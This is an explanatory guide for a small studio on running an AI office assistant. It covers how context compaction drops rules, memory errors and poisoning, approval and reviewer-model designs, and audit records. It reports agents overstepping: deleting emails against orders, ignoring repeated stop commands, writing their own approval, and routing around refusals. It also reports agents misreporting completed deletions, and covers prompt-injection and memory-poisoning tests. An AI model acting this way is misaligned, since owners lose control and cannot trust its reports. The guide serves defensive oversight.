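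Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", had used OpenClaw for weeks on a small test inbox, where it suggested emails to archive or delete and waited for her decision. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in its files.

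In February 2026 she gave it her real inbox, which was much larger. She again asked for suggestions and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to posts reproduced in Willison (2026). The assistant began deleting emails in bulk. A comment in one of its commands described trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, told it to stop and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW", but the deletions continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed all the processes.

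After an OpenClaw agent deleted her emails, a Meta AI safety researcher asked it whether it remembered her instruction. The agent said it remembered the instruction and had broken it by trashing and archiving hundreds of emails, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. It also said it had written a "hard rule" into MEMORY.md, its long-term memory file, to show the plan, get explicit approval and then execute.

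Yue says the large inbox triggered compaction and her instruction was lost in the process, but she did not rule out other causes. When someone suggested that a "be proactive" instruction was to blame, she answered that she might have missed one. The assistant's claim to remember the rule isn't evidence either way, because her question had just repeated it. Compaction also doesn't fully explain why the assistant kept going after three orders to stop, all given only minutes earlier.

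### What compaction does to an instruction

OpenClaw's documentation describes compaction in enough detail to follow what happens to a rule that an owner types into a chat:

1. After each turn, the harness compares the length of the session with the context window, less a reserve of at least 20,000 tokens by default. With a 200,000-token window, compaction starts once the session passes 180,000. It also starts if the model rejects a request as too long.
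2. Shortly before that point, by default 4,000 tokens earlier, the harness runs a hidden turn that asks the model to save important information to its memory files. The harness skips this step during heartbeats and when the assistant can't write to its workspace.
3. A model summarises the older messages. The harness keeps the most recent ones word for word, about 20,000 tokens of them by default.
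4. From then on, the model receives the summary and the recent messages. The older messages stay in a transcript on disk, but the model no longer sees them.
5. When the session fills up again, the harness condenses the old summary together with newer messages. If the first summary omitted a rule, nothing in this process brings it back.

An instruction like Yue's comes at the start of the session, before hundreds of emails. When compaction begins, it is among the oldest text and a tiny fraction of the whole. Compaction does not affect rules in OpenClaw's instruction files, because the harness inserts those files on every turn, outside the conversation it summarises.

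### How often rules disappear

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested how an assistant behaves when compaction removes a rule. Each session opened with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. Ordinary work followed, then a request that conflicted with the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. The main experiment covered seven models and 1,323 episodes, including control conditions.

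The models never broke the rule in 189 episodes when it was in their context. After a single compaction, they broke it in 30% of episodes. When Chen gave them no rule, they took the prohibited action 47% of the time, so compaction removed nearly two thirds of the rule's effect. The rate after compaction varied widely by model, with 0% for GLM-5.1 and 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

Chen then checked whether each summary still contained the rule, using five of the models. None of the 90 episodes where the summary kept the rule ended in a violation, compared with 38% of the 315 where the summary dropped it. These counts include some episodes with deliberately hostile text, but three judging models rechecked 81 compaction episodes and found almost the same rates, 0% and 40%. In a separate experiment with GLM-5.1, a summary without the rule led to violations in 60% of runs, and restoring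 the rule to the same summary brought the rate back to zero.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a $100 spending limit or writing only in English. The increase was 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number, because models often refuse those requests without being told to. An assistant that still refuses to reveal a password may therefore have already lost the studio's rule about quotations.

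The effect also depended on where the rule was stored. In a test of three models with organisation-specific rules, compaction added no violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness places before the conversation and does not summarise. It added 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool's output. Saving a rule as a "memory" gives no protection if the harness treats it as part of the conversation. Protection depends on whether the harness loads the rule again after compaction.

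Chen's remedy is for the harness to store the rules outside the conversation and insert them word for word after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models. In a separate test with three models, the assistants still completed 99% of permitted actions, so the repeated rules did not make them refuse legitimate work.

The 30% figure is not a forecast for any particular product, because Chen designed every scenario so that a rule and a request would conflict, and deliberately kept the summaries short. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that preserved the rule dropped from 88% to 23%.

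Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on Yue's case. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. After compaction, a scripted message such as "keep going" asked it to continue but did not approve any deletions. The agent deleted emails in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of them afterwards. The instruction to wait was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction. The 100 sessions came from only 20 different summaries, so the exact rate is uncertain.

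Repeating the rule straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Keeping a rule in context helps a great deal, but the agent can still break it. In one of the remaining failures, the agent wrote its own approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool.

More rules seem to survive in real work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 sessions of people working with coding agents and found that 81% of the users' 269 instructions survived the next compaction. Wang and colleagues found that only 17% did in their main tests, but they planted the rules in conversations of about 100,000 tokens, many stitched together from unrelated ones, and mostly used open models to write the summaries. The figure from real sessions is the better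 guide to ordinary use, although it comes from programming rather than email.

Prohibitions did much worse than that average, with summaries losing 37% of the instructions about what not to do or touch but only 6% of those about what to build. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it doesn't need the prohibitions for that. If every compaction had a 37% chance of dropping a prohibition, the prohibition would have about a one in four chance of surviving three compactions.

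### Which rules to enforce and where to put the rest

The owner should start by writing down every rule the assistant is meant to follow, including those given only in chat, and for each one ask what would happen if the assistant had never read it. If the result would be lost work, a leaked file or a wrong message to a client, the rule should become an enforced limit. VelvetShark, a maintainer of OpenClaw's code, makes the same point in a guide to its memory: "Prompts aren't enforcement." Yue's assistant only had to read her mail and make suggestions. It could have done that with read-only access, and the mail service would have rejected every deletion.

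The studio could sort its rules like this:

| Rule | Where the studio puts it | If a summary drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete a client's email | Read-only access to the mailbox | The mail service still refuses |
| Never send a quotation without approval | No permission to send | The mail service still refuses |
| Leave finished projects alone | Those folders stay outside the assistant's file access | The file service still refuses |
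| Offer clients afternoon slots first | Instruction file | The harness inserts the rule again on the next turn |
| Start file names with the project number | Instruction file | The harness inserts the rule again on the next turn |
| Skip the museum project today | The chat | The assistant may work on it |

In OpenClaw, general working rules belong in the instruction file AGENTS.md. The owner should keep it short and put the most important rules first, since the harness cuts off long files. A setting that is off by default can repeat chosen sections of AGENTS.md after each compaction, much as Chen recommends.

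Yue's assistant put the "hard rule" in MEMORY.md, which is a weaker place for a rule. OpenClaw doesn't load this file in group chats, so the rule would be missing whenever someone gave the assistant work in a shared channel. Where the file does load, the rule is still an instruction to the model, as Yue's original message was.

The owner of a hosted assistant often can't see which text the provider reloads. If the product has a settings field for permanent instructions, that is a better place for a rule than the chat, but the owner can only find out whether the rule stays in effect through a long session by testing it.

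Rules for a single job can stay in the chat if the owner words them firmly and repeats them. Wang and colleagues found that one summariser kept 24% of plainly worded rules and 38% of those that began "This is an important constraint". It kept 36% of rules stated at the start of a session and 80% of those in the last message before compaction. Splitting a large job into sessions short enough to avoid compaction, and stating the rule at the start of each, is safer still. One hundred emails of the average length in Wang and colleagues' mailbox come to about 34,000 tokens, which fits easily in most current context windows.

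### Testing whether a rule survives

Yue's weeks of success on a small inbox told her little about a session long enough to need compaction. A useful test has to be at least as long as the real work:

1. Set up a test mailbox with several hundred harmless emails, and give the assistant no access to any other account.
2. Allow it to delete emails there, since a read-only account would hide a broken rule.
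3. Put the rule where it will be in real use, then ask for suggested deletions across the whole mailbox.
4. Confirm that compaction took place. In OpenClaw's verbose mode, the harness announces each one and gives a running count. The owner can also force one with the command /compact.
5. Write "keep going", without anything that could pass for approval.
6. Look in the mailbox's trash rather than asking the assistant what it did.

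Forcing compaction early in a short chat is a poor substitute for the full test. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the best summarisers kept about 90% of rules in tool-using sessions of 10,000 tokens, but a far smaller share at 100,000.

One clean run is weak evidence that the assistant will keep following the rule. An assistant that breaks the rule 30% of the time will pass three tests in a row about one time in three (0.7³ = 0.34). Even after ten clean runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% (the upper 95% confidence limit). The test can show that a rule is in the wrong place, but passing it doesn't justify removing an enforced limit that protects clients.

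The owner should repeat the test when the provider changes the model or how it summarises. In one of Chen's experiments, GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A provider that switched to a cheaper model for summaries could therefore cause the assistant to break the owner's rules more often, even if the main model stayed the same.

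### How memory goes wrong

Memory protects information from compaction, but it also preserves mistakes, and *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) warns that a single stored error can spread over time. The studio might find any of the following in its assistant's memory:

| Problem | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | A client accepts quotations without tax | Replace it with the correct fact and its source |
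| Never agreed | Decline all weekend site visits, which the assistant once suggested and nobody answered | Delete it, or have the owner confirm it |
| Outdated | Last year's hourly rate | Remove the old rate when adding the new one |
| Too general | The owner likes things done quickly | Limit it to the situation it came from |
| Planted | A supplier has new bank details, according to an email | Delete it and phone the supplier |

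The second problem is easy to miss because the entry looks like an ordinary instruction. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 160 scenarios to study it in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*. In one scenario, an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches. The user agrees in the first version and moves on without answering in the second. When another pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second. The best combination of model and memory system got both versions right in only 23% of cases.

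Even with access to the full conversation, models got only 3% to 14% of the pairs right. Labels showing whether each proposal had been accepted raised one model's score from 9% to 34% and another's from 7% to 41%, while a third stayed near zero. The models were mostly small, cheap versions, so larger ones may do better. Even so, an owner who finds a suggestion that nobody accepted should delete it rather than label it as unaccepted.

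Outdated entries can cause errors even after the owner has supplied new information. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) examined 25 wrong recommendations from an agent with long-term memory and traced 16 to old entries that the agent had failed to discard. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that an old memory could still influence an agent's answer even when the agent had recognised the newer one. The studio should therefore delete last year's hourly rate instead of writing the new rate beneath it.

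Automatic updates can introduce new errors. *MemTrace* (2026) describes a memory of an artwork that someone had made "last week". When the memory system updated the entry, it changed the date from August to October. This mistake is less likely when entries use full dates instead of phrases like "last week" or "next month".

General descriptions of a person can affect decisions in unrelated tasks. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports tests in which agents failed by being too agreeable 19.3% of the time without memory and roughly 37.5% to 44.9% of the time with it. Remembered traits, such as being fast or tolerant of risk, can also silently change an agent's settings for approval and rollback, according to the same paper. The studio is safer without "The owner likes things done quickly" in a memory file, though the line may look harmless.

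Outsiders can also plant entries in the assistant's memory. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) lists the poisoning of memory stores as an emerging concern. If the assistant saves a sentence from a stranger's email even once, that sentence can return in later sessions without the email that would have made the owner suspicious. A planted entry may read just like a genuine one, so the owner has to check where an entry came from. The studio should never send money to an account whose number it knows only from the assistant's memory.

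### Inspecting, correcting and deleting entries

According to OpenClaw's *Memory*, the model retains only what the assistant writes to disk. These records are text files, so the owner can open MEMORY.md and the daily logs in any text editor and search them for a client's name.

An empty memory page doesn't prove that a commercial assistant has stored nothing. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of privacy risks in these assistants, distinguishes visible memory, which users can read, from internal memory, which may stay hidden. An assistant may also draw on earlier chats without creating a memory entry.

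Suppose the third designer notices a quotation without tax and suspects the assistant's memory. The owner would correct it as follows:

1. Search every memory file for the client's name and for "tax", and find out where the wrong entry came from.
2. Replace the entry with one that gives the fact, its source, its date and its scope, such as: "Include tax in all quotations to this client. Source: client's email, 6 October 2026. Applies to quotations only."
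3. Remove copies from the daily logs, the instruction files and any saved procedures.
4. End the current session, since its summary may still contain the mistake, and start a new one.
5. Ask for a draft quotation to that client without mentioning tax.
6. Check earlier quotations to the same client for the same error.

Saved procedures are easy to overlook. An assistant that has prepared several quotations may save the steps as a skill (a set of instructions for a recurring task) and copy the wrong tax rule into it. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* argues that a deletion must still work after this kind of copying. In practice, the owner has to find the copies or test for them.

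With a commercial assistant, the owner may have to delete both the memory entry and the chats it came from. *FORGETMENOT* describes these as separate ways to remove a memory. The owner can then test the deletion by starting a new session and giving the assistant a task that depends on the old fact, which is more reliable than accepting its statement that it has forgotten. If the mistake keeps coming back and no visible entry explains it, the owner can switch memory off, if the product allows it, and see whether the mistake stops.

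Deleting confidential information requires more care than correcting a mistake. After the owner removes a client's message from MEMORY.md, OpenClaw's transcripts can still contain it, and the assistant may be able to open them. The owner also has to delete the transcript and any backups the studio no longer needs.

### Finding changes to the assistant's own instructions

The current text of an instruction file doesn't show the owner what used to be there. If the assistant deletes "never offer a discount" from AGENTS.md, the remaining file may look normal. The same is true of memory. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) notes that users who can view an assistant's memory see only its contents at one moment, with no sign of what the assistant discarded.

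The owner therefore needs dated copies to compare. Git, a free program that records versions of files, can show which lines have been added or removed. The studio should keep its reference copy in an account the assistant can't reach, or the assistant could change both versions. For a hosted assistant, the owner can paste the permanent instructions and visible memories into a dated document and compare it with the settings page at each regular review.

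Some changes will be useful, such as a saved request to copy the owner in on quotations. But if the assistant recorded that request as "copy the owner in on all client email", it made the rule broader than the owner intended. The owner should correct the wording and then save the approved version as the new reference copy.

An owner can also prevent such changes by making AGENTS.md read-only while leaving the memory files writable. If the whole workspace were locked, OpenClaw would skip the turn that saves information before compaction. The lock should belong to a different computer account from the one the assistant runs under, because an assistant with command-line access might otherwise remove it.

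If the file is locked, the owner has to add each new rule by hand. For a studio that changes its working rules a few times a month, that takes minutes. It also gives the owner a chance to notice when a new rule should be an enforced limit.

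## Deciding which actions need approval

Some actions, such as answering clients, are too useful to block but need a person's judgement. For these, the assistant can prepare the action and wait for someone to approve it.

Approval protects the studio only if the person notices the bad request among the good ones. Four designs divide the job of catching bad requests differently between people and software.

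| Design | What happens before an action | In the studio |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The harness asks a person every time | The designers answer 60 prompts a day |
| Review by a second model | Another model checks the action, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person | The second model stops a folder of drawings from going to a public website |
| Rules written in advance | The harness applies the owner's rule for that kind of action: allow, ask or never | The assistant files drawings freely, asks before writing to clients and never deletes anything |
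| Approval of a plan | A person approves the planned steps and checks progress at set points | The owner corrects the proposed dates before the assistant contacts anyone |

An owner can combine these designs, and most products do. An "ask" rule, for instance, leads straight back to approval of a single action.

### How carefully people read prompts

The most detailed figures from a provider concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%.

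A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reader will approve 97 out of 100 requests if 97 are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran a test in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 professional testers who believed they were joining a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

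The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but most testers missed the command even when they were fresh. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so an owner protecting real client files might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was promoting a feature that replaces prompts.

People who use such agents at work describe similar habits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 software practitioners answered the questions about permissions. 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Because these answers are self-reported, people are probably less careful in practice.

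About 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. People are therefore more likely to read a rare prompt about something serious carefully than yet another prompt about a file name.

Too many approval prompts can also lead people to disable them altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

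### Review by a second model

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with review by a second model. The agent can read files and edit inside the project folder without review. For other actions, the second model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it reasons through the case before deciding.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the exact actions the agent requests. The harness withholds the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't argue the reviewer into a bad decision. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, which might contain a prompt injection. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking a person.

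Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with 1,053 people. In a harder test, an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 overreaching actions from Anthropic employees' real sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. That version also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At the same rate, the studio would see one unnecessary block about every four working days.

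In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. A designer at the studio could easily cause this error by writing "sort out the museum quotation", which a reviewer might take as permission to send it.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test gives little evidence of how much protection the reviewer added.

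All these results concern coding, but Anthropic announced on 22 October 2026 that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Some owners will therefore have a model reviewing actions without having chosen it. Anthropic said in an earlier post that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The same caution makes sense for client email, because a second model has no access to what the third designer agreed with a client over the phone. The studio could use a second model as an extra check on actions that run without approval, while a person still approves messages to clients.

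### Yan's experiment with ordinary users

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared approval of each action, review by a model, and rules written in advance. The 113 participants lived in the United States and had no professional software background. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant handled an inbox and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans.

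The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass that nobody had asked for.

One group of participants approved or refused each of the 18 actions. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant for approval. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

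| | Approval of each action | Model review | Participants' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time on rules and prompts | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for differences between actions and their order, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every group, so nobody achieved a good score by refusing everything. The rules did not reliably save time compared with approving each action.

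#### Where the rules failed

The 35 participants wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen participants chose "ask" for all four categories. With an "ask" rule, the person still has to decide when each request arrives.

The 35 people faced 245 overreaching actions between them. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. Their "ask" rules produced prompts for the other 199, and participants approved 133 of those. Participants had therefore explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

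Participants with their own rules also approved each kind of overreach more often when a prompt appeared:

| Overreaching action | Approval of each action | Model review | Participants' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
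| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of this gap arises because people who chose "never" for private information got no prompt about private messages, so the percentage left out the most reluctant people. That can't explain the whole gap, because even when everyone is counted, the assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35 people with rules (54%), compared with 12 of the 34 who approved every action (35%).

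Yan's experiment can't show what else caused the difference. People who had set rules may have assumed that anything reaching them had already passed a filter, or felt they had done their checking at the start, but Yan did not ask them. They reported feeling about as much in control as the other groups, so an owner's sense of control is a poor guide to how much a design blocks.

Both actions involving private information were overreach, yet 23 people chose "ask" for that category. If all 35 people in the group had chosen "never", 36 of the 148 overreaching actions would not have run. With their other decisions unchanged, the group would have blocked 54% of overreach, about the same as the group with model review. But the participants couldn't know in advance that no task would need private information, and firm rules can also block necessary actions, as the "never" rules in the experiment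 did 11 times.

#### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment didn't affect anyone's real money or messages, and people may take more care when those are at stake. The session lasted about 11 minutes, including questionnaires. Eighteen prompts are too few to test what happens when an owner answers 60 a day for months, so approval of each action probably worked better in the experiment than it would in an office.

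The experiment also provides little evidence about mistakes by a reviewing model, because that model had flagged all seven cases of overreach. The group with that model differed from the others only in what people decided when asked. The three designs differed in several ways. The four broad categories may also have pushed people towards "ask" because no firmer answer fitted every case.

Some participants may have welcomed help beyond the assigned task, especially the call to the airport, which at least 84% of each group approved. But even excluding that call, people with their own rules approved 61% of the prompts about overreach, compared with 32% among people asked to approve every action.

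After the first round of recruitment, Yan added participants to the rules group without random assignment. Among the 94 participants from the first round, who were randomly assigned, the differences were larger, at 25 and 19 points, but only 16 of those people had written rules.

### Approving a plan, then checking along the way

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. People may find a plan easier to judge because it shows what the agent is trying to achieve. They are also more likely to change their minds about what they want when reading a plan than when reading a single command, so the difference doesn't only reflect how closely they pay attention.

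Even a good plan can go wrong partway through. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies when an agent should stop and let a person confirm its work. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a ten-step task has a 35% chance of finishing without an error (0.9¹⁰). Checking after every step wastes time, but checking only at the end can mean searching the whole task for the error and redoing most of the work.

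They built a model that chooses the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. Suppose a stretch has n steps, each correct with probability p. Checking the result takes time c, inspecting one step takes d and redoing one step takes r. Leaving aside the work after the checkpoint and the time to explain the correction, the expected cost of the stretch is:

c + Σ pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p) × [md + (n − m + 1)r], summed over m = 1 to n

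Here m is the position of the first error. The person inspects every step up to that point, and the agent redoes everything from there on. Longer stretches between checkpoints mean fewer checks but more steps to inspect and redo after each error. The model works backwards from the last step to find the best set of checkpoints.

Forty-eight people tried these checkpoints in a simulated shopping task, an image-editing task and a cooking game. With checkpoints, they finished in 229 seconds on average, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Thirty-nine (81%) preferred the checkpoints. Checkpoints shortened the task by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late.

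Six of each person's seven trials contained a deliberate error, so checkpoints would save less time with a more reliable assistant. The model also includes only time, not harm. Zhou and colleagues suggest that high-stakes actions may need a mandatory checkpoint however accurate the agent is.

Other evidence favours an early check. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed one piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplied it later. In one set of tasks, agents that learned the missing goal after 10% of the work succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time, almost as often as agents with full instructions (80%). The rate fell to 50% when agents learned the goal after 30% of the work, and to 39% when they learned it after 70%, which was no better than never learning it.

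Missing input, such as which data to use, caused less damage, and supplying it halfway through a task still helped slightly. These results come from small groups of tasks with no human participants, but they fit the finding about early errors. Both suggest that the owner should first check whether the assistant has understood the goal.

An owner shouldn't rely on the assistant to ask for guidance. In a separate test with incomplete instructions, Gulati and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked for help in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through the work, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may behave differently, but the owner can avoid the problem by requiring a plan at the start.

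For the studio, approving a plan suits jobs with many connected steps, such as arranging site visits with six contractors. The owner checks the dates, people and purpose before the assistant begins, then checks again before it sends any message. Approving the plan should not count as approving the messages, since the assistant may not have written them yet.

### How many requests one person can judge

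Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, describes a simple model of a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer's chance of catching a bad action depends on how many requests have already arrived:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the position of the request in the queue and C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before attention fades. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every bad action up to the 25th request. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each request, to 80% at the 35th and 30% at the 60th, but never falls below 20%.

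Turan applied the model to 125 coding actions. With C = 25, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the software asked for approval on 64% of all actions. It then let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when it asked about every action. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the result shows what would happen if reviewers tired in this way.

The studio can use the model to compare asking about all 60 daily actions with asking about only a selected 20. Suppose one person answers every prompt and starts each day fresh, and one bad action is equally likely to appear anywhere in the queue. If the assistant asks about everything, the average of r(ℓ) over 60 requests is 0.79, so the person catches the bad action 79% of the time. If it asks about 20, the person catches the bad action whenever it is among them. The shorter list is better only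 if it includes the bad action more than 79% of the time.

Twenty actions picked at random would include a given action only a third of the time, so the studio has to choose them by their possible consequences. It could ask about the 14 actions that reach outsiders, the four internal meetings, and two filings that would replace an existing drawing. The selection works if those 20 account for most of the possible harm, even if they miss small mistakes such as a misfiled drawing.

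The threshold depends heavily on C, which nobody has measured for this kind of work:

| Requests before attention fades (C) | Caught when asked about all 60 | How often the selected 20 must include the bad action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | More than 63% |
| 25 | 79% | More than 79% |
| 50 | 98% | More than 98% |

The model also has a fresh reviewer catching every bad action, which is optimistic. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If the studio's reviewer started at that rate and declined steadily to 5% by the 50th prompt, asking about all 60 actions would catch a bad one about 10% of the time. Asking about only 20 would catch about 14% of the bad actions among them. The shorter list would therefore catch more bad actions overall if it included the bad action more than about 68% of the time, but the reviewer would miss most of them with either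 list.

Yan's participants did much better when they approved every action, blocking 60% of overreach. This may be partly because they read short descriptions of everyday actions, while Anthropic's testers saw technical commands. Under all these assumptions, approval prompts can reduce the number of bad messages a studio sends, but an action that could ruin the business needs an enforced limit.

### What a good prompt shows

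A prompt should let the person decide without opening anything else. For the client who wants to move Thursday's presentation, it could read:

| Part of the prompt | What the designer sees |
|---|---|
| Recipient | The client's project manager, at an address the studio has used before |
| Effect | Sends the reply below and moves the presentation from Thursday 8 October to Wednesday 14 October at 2 pm |
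| Reversibility | The studio can't unsend the reply, and moving the meeting back would need the client's agreement |
| Reason | The client's email of 6 October, with a link |

The full text of the reply should appear directly underneath, because a prompt with only the question "Allow the assistant to use email?" gives the designer nothing to judge.

The harness should fill in the recipient and effect from the action itself. If the assistant writes its own description, any mistake in the assistant's understanding will also appear in the prompt. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its reviewing model for a similar reason. A warning such as "first message to this address" would also help, because Salerno and colleagues found that unexpected requests receive more attention.

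They recommend showing whether an action can be undone and how, with stronger warnings when it can't. They also point out that "deny" can mean either "not this way" or "drop this task". One of their interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. A designer who refuses to let the assistant send the full drawings to a contractor doesn't want it to paste them into a document instead. The prompt should therefore offer the two meanings as separate choices.

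### Turning approvals into rules

Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule for the person to confirm, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline, so it doesn't show that the person wants the same decision every time.

The studio can avoid this problem by counting corrections instead of approvals. If a designer has read 80 proposals for internal meetings and found nothing to correct, the true error rate is probably below 4% (the upper 95% confidence limit). That may be low enough for internal meetings but not for quotations.

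Yan also proposes giving people a short countdown to cancel reversible actions before they go ahead. This would suit internal meetings once the studio trusts the assistant with them, because nobody has to click anything when the proposal is right. It would be a poor fit for client email, because the message would go out if the person missed the notification.

### A starting set of rules for the studio

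The following rules cover all 60 daily actions. They assume that the assistant has finished a trial period in which it only made suggestions.

| Action | Times a day | Rule | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a note to a project's record | 18 | Allow | Selected project folders only |
| File or rename a drawing | 22 | Allow | Only where no existing file would be replaced |
| Replace an existing drawing | 2 | Ask | The prompt shows both versions and their dates |
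| Move an internal meeting | 4 | Ask | The prompt lists everyone affected |
| Move a client meeting | 3 | Ask | The project's lead approves |
| Answer a routine client question | 9 | Ask | The project's lead reads the full reply |
| Send a quotation or agree to extra work | 1 | Ask | The project's lead checks the price against the project's record |
| Share a folder outside the studio | 1 | Never | A designer does it by hand |
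| Permanently delete an email or drawing | 0 | Never | A designer does it by hand |

On an ordinary day, 40 actions run without a prompt and 19 need one, which is about six prompts for each of the three people. A designer shares the remaining folder. The rules forbid two actions outright, because both are rare and a person can do them in a minute.

If nobody answers an approval request, the assistant should leave the action undone and list it at the end of the day. If silence counted as approval, the assistant would be supervised least when people are too busy to respond.

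The studio also has to check how its product applies the rules. Some software uses a model to categorize each action. Yan built such a system and found that, in simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. The studio should therefore enforce its two "never" rules through account permissions wherever the service allows it. For the "ask" rules, the owner can have the assistant attempt each action once in a test account and confirm that a prompt appears before the assistant acts.

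## Keeping a record that does not rely on the assistant's word

An assistant's own report of what it did today may help the owner decide where to look, but it is poor evidence because the model writes it from the text in its context window. If compaction has removed part of the day's record, or a tool returned "done" without listing what changed, the model writes the report without that information.

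*Agents of Chaos* describes several cases in which an assistant reported finishing a task but the state of the system showed otherwise. Some assistants claimed to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible. In a dispute about confidentiality, an assistant called Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email client without properly checking that the information was gone. Switching off a mail program doesn't remove messages from the mail company's server, so an owner could only have found out whether the information was gone by looking in the mailbox.

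Zhong and colleagues studied public reports of coding agents misusing files. In cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on unaware in 68%, apologised in 21% and gave a false account in 11%. People post such reports because something went wrong, so the figures can't show how often an assistant gives false accounts in everyday use.

### What users of Instinct and Muse could not tell

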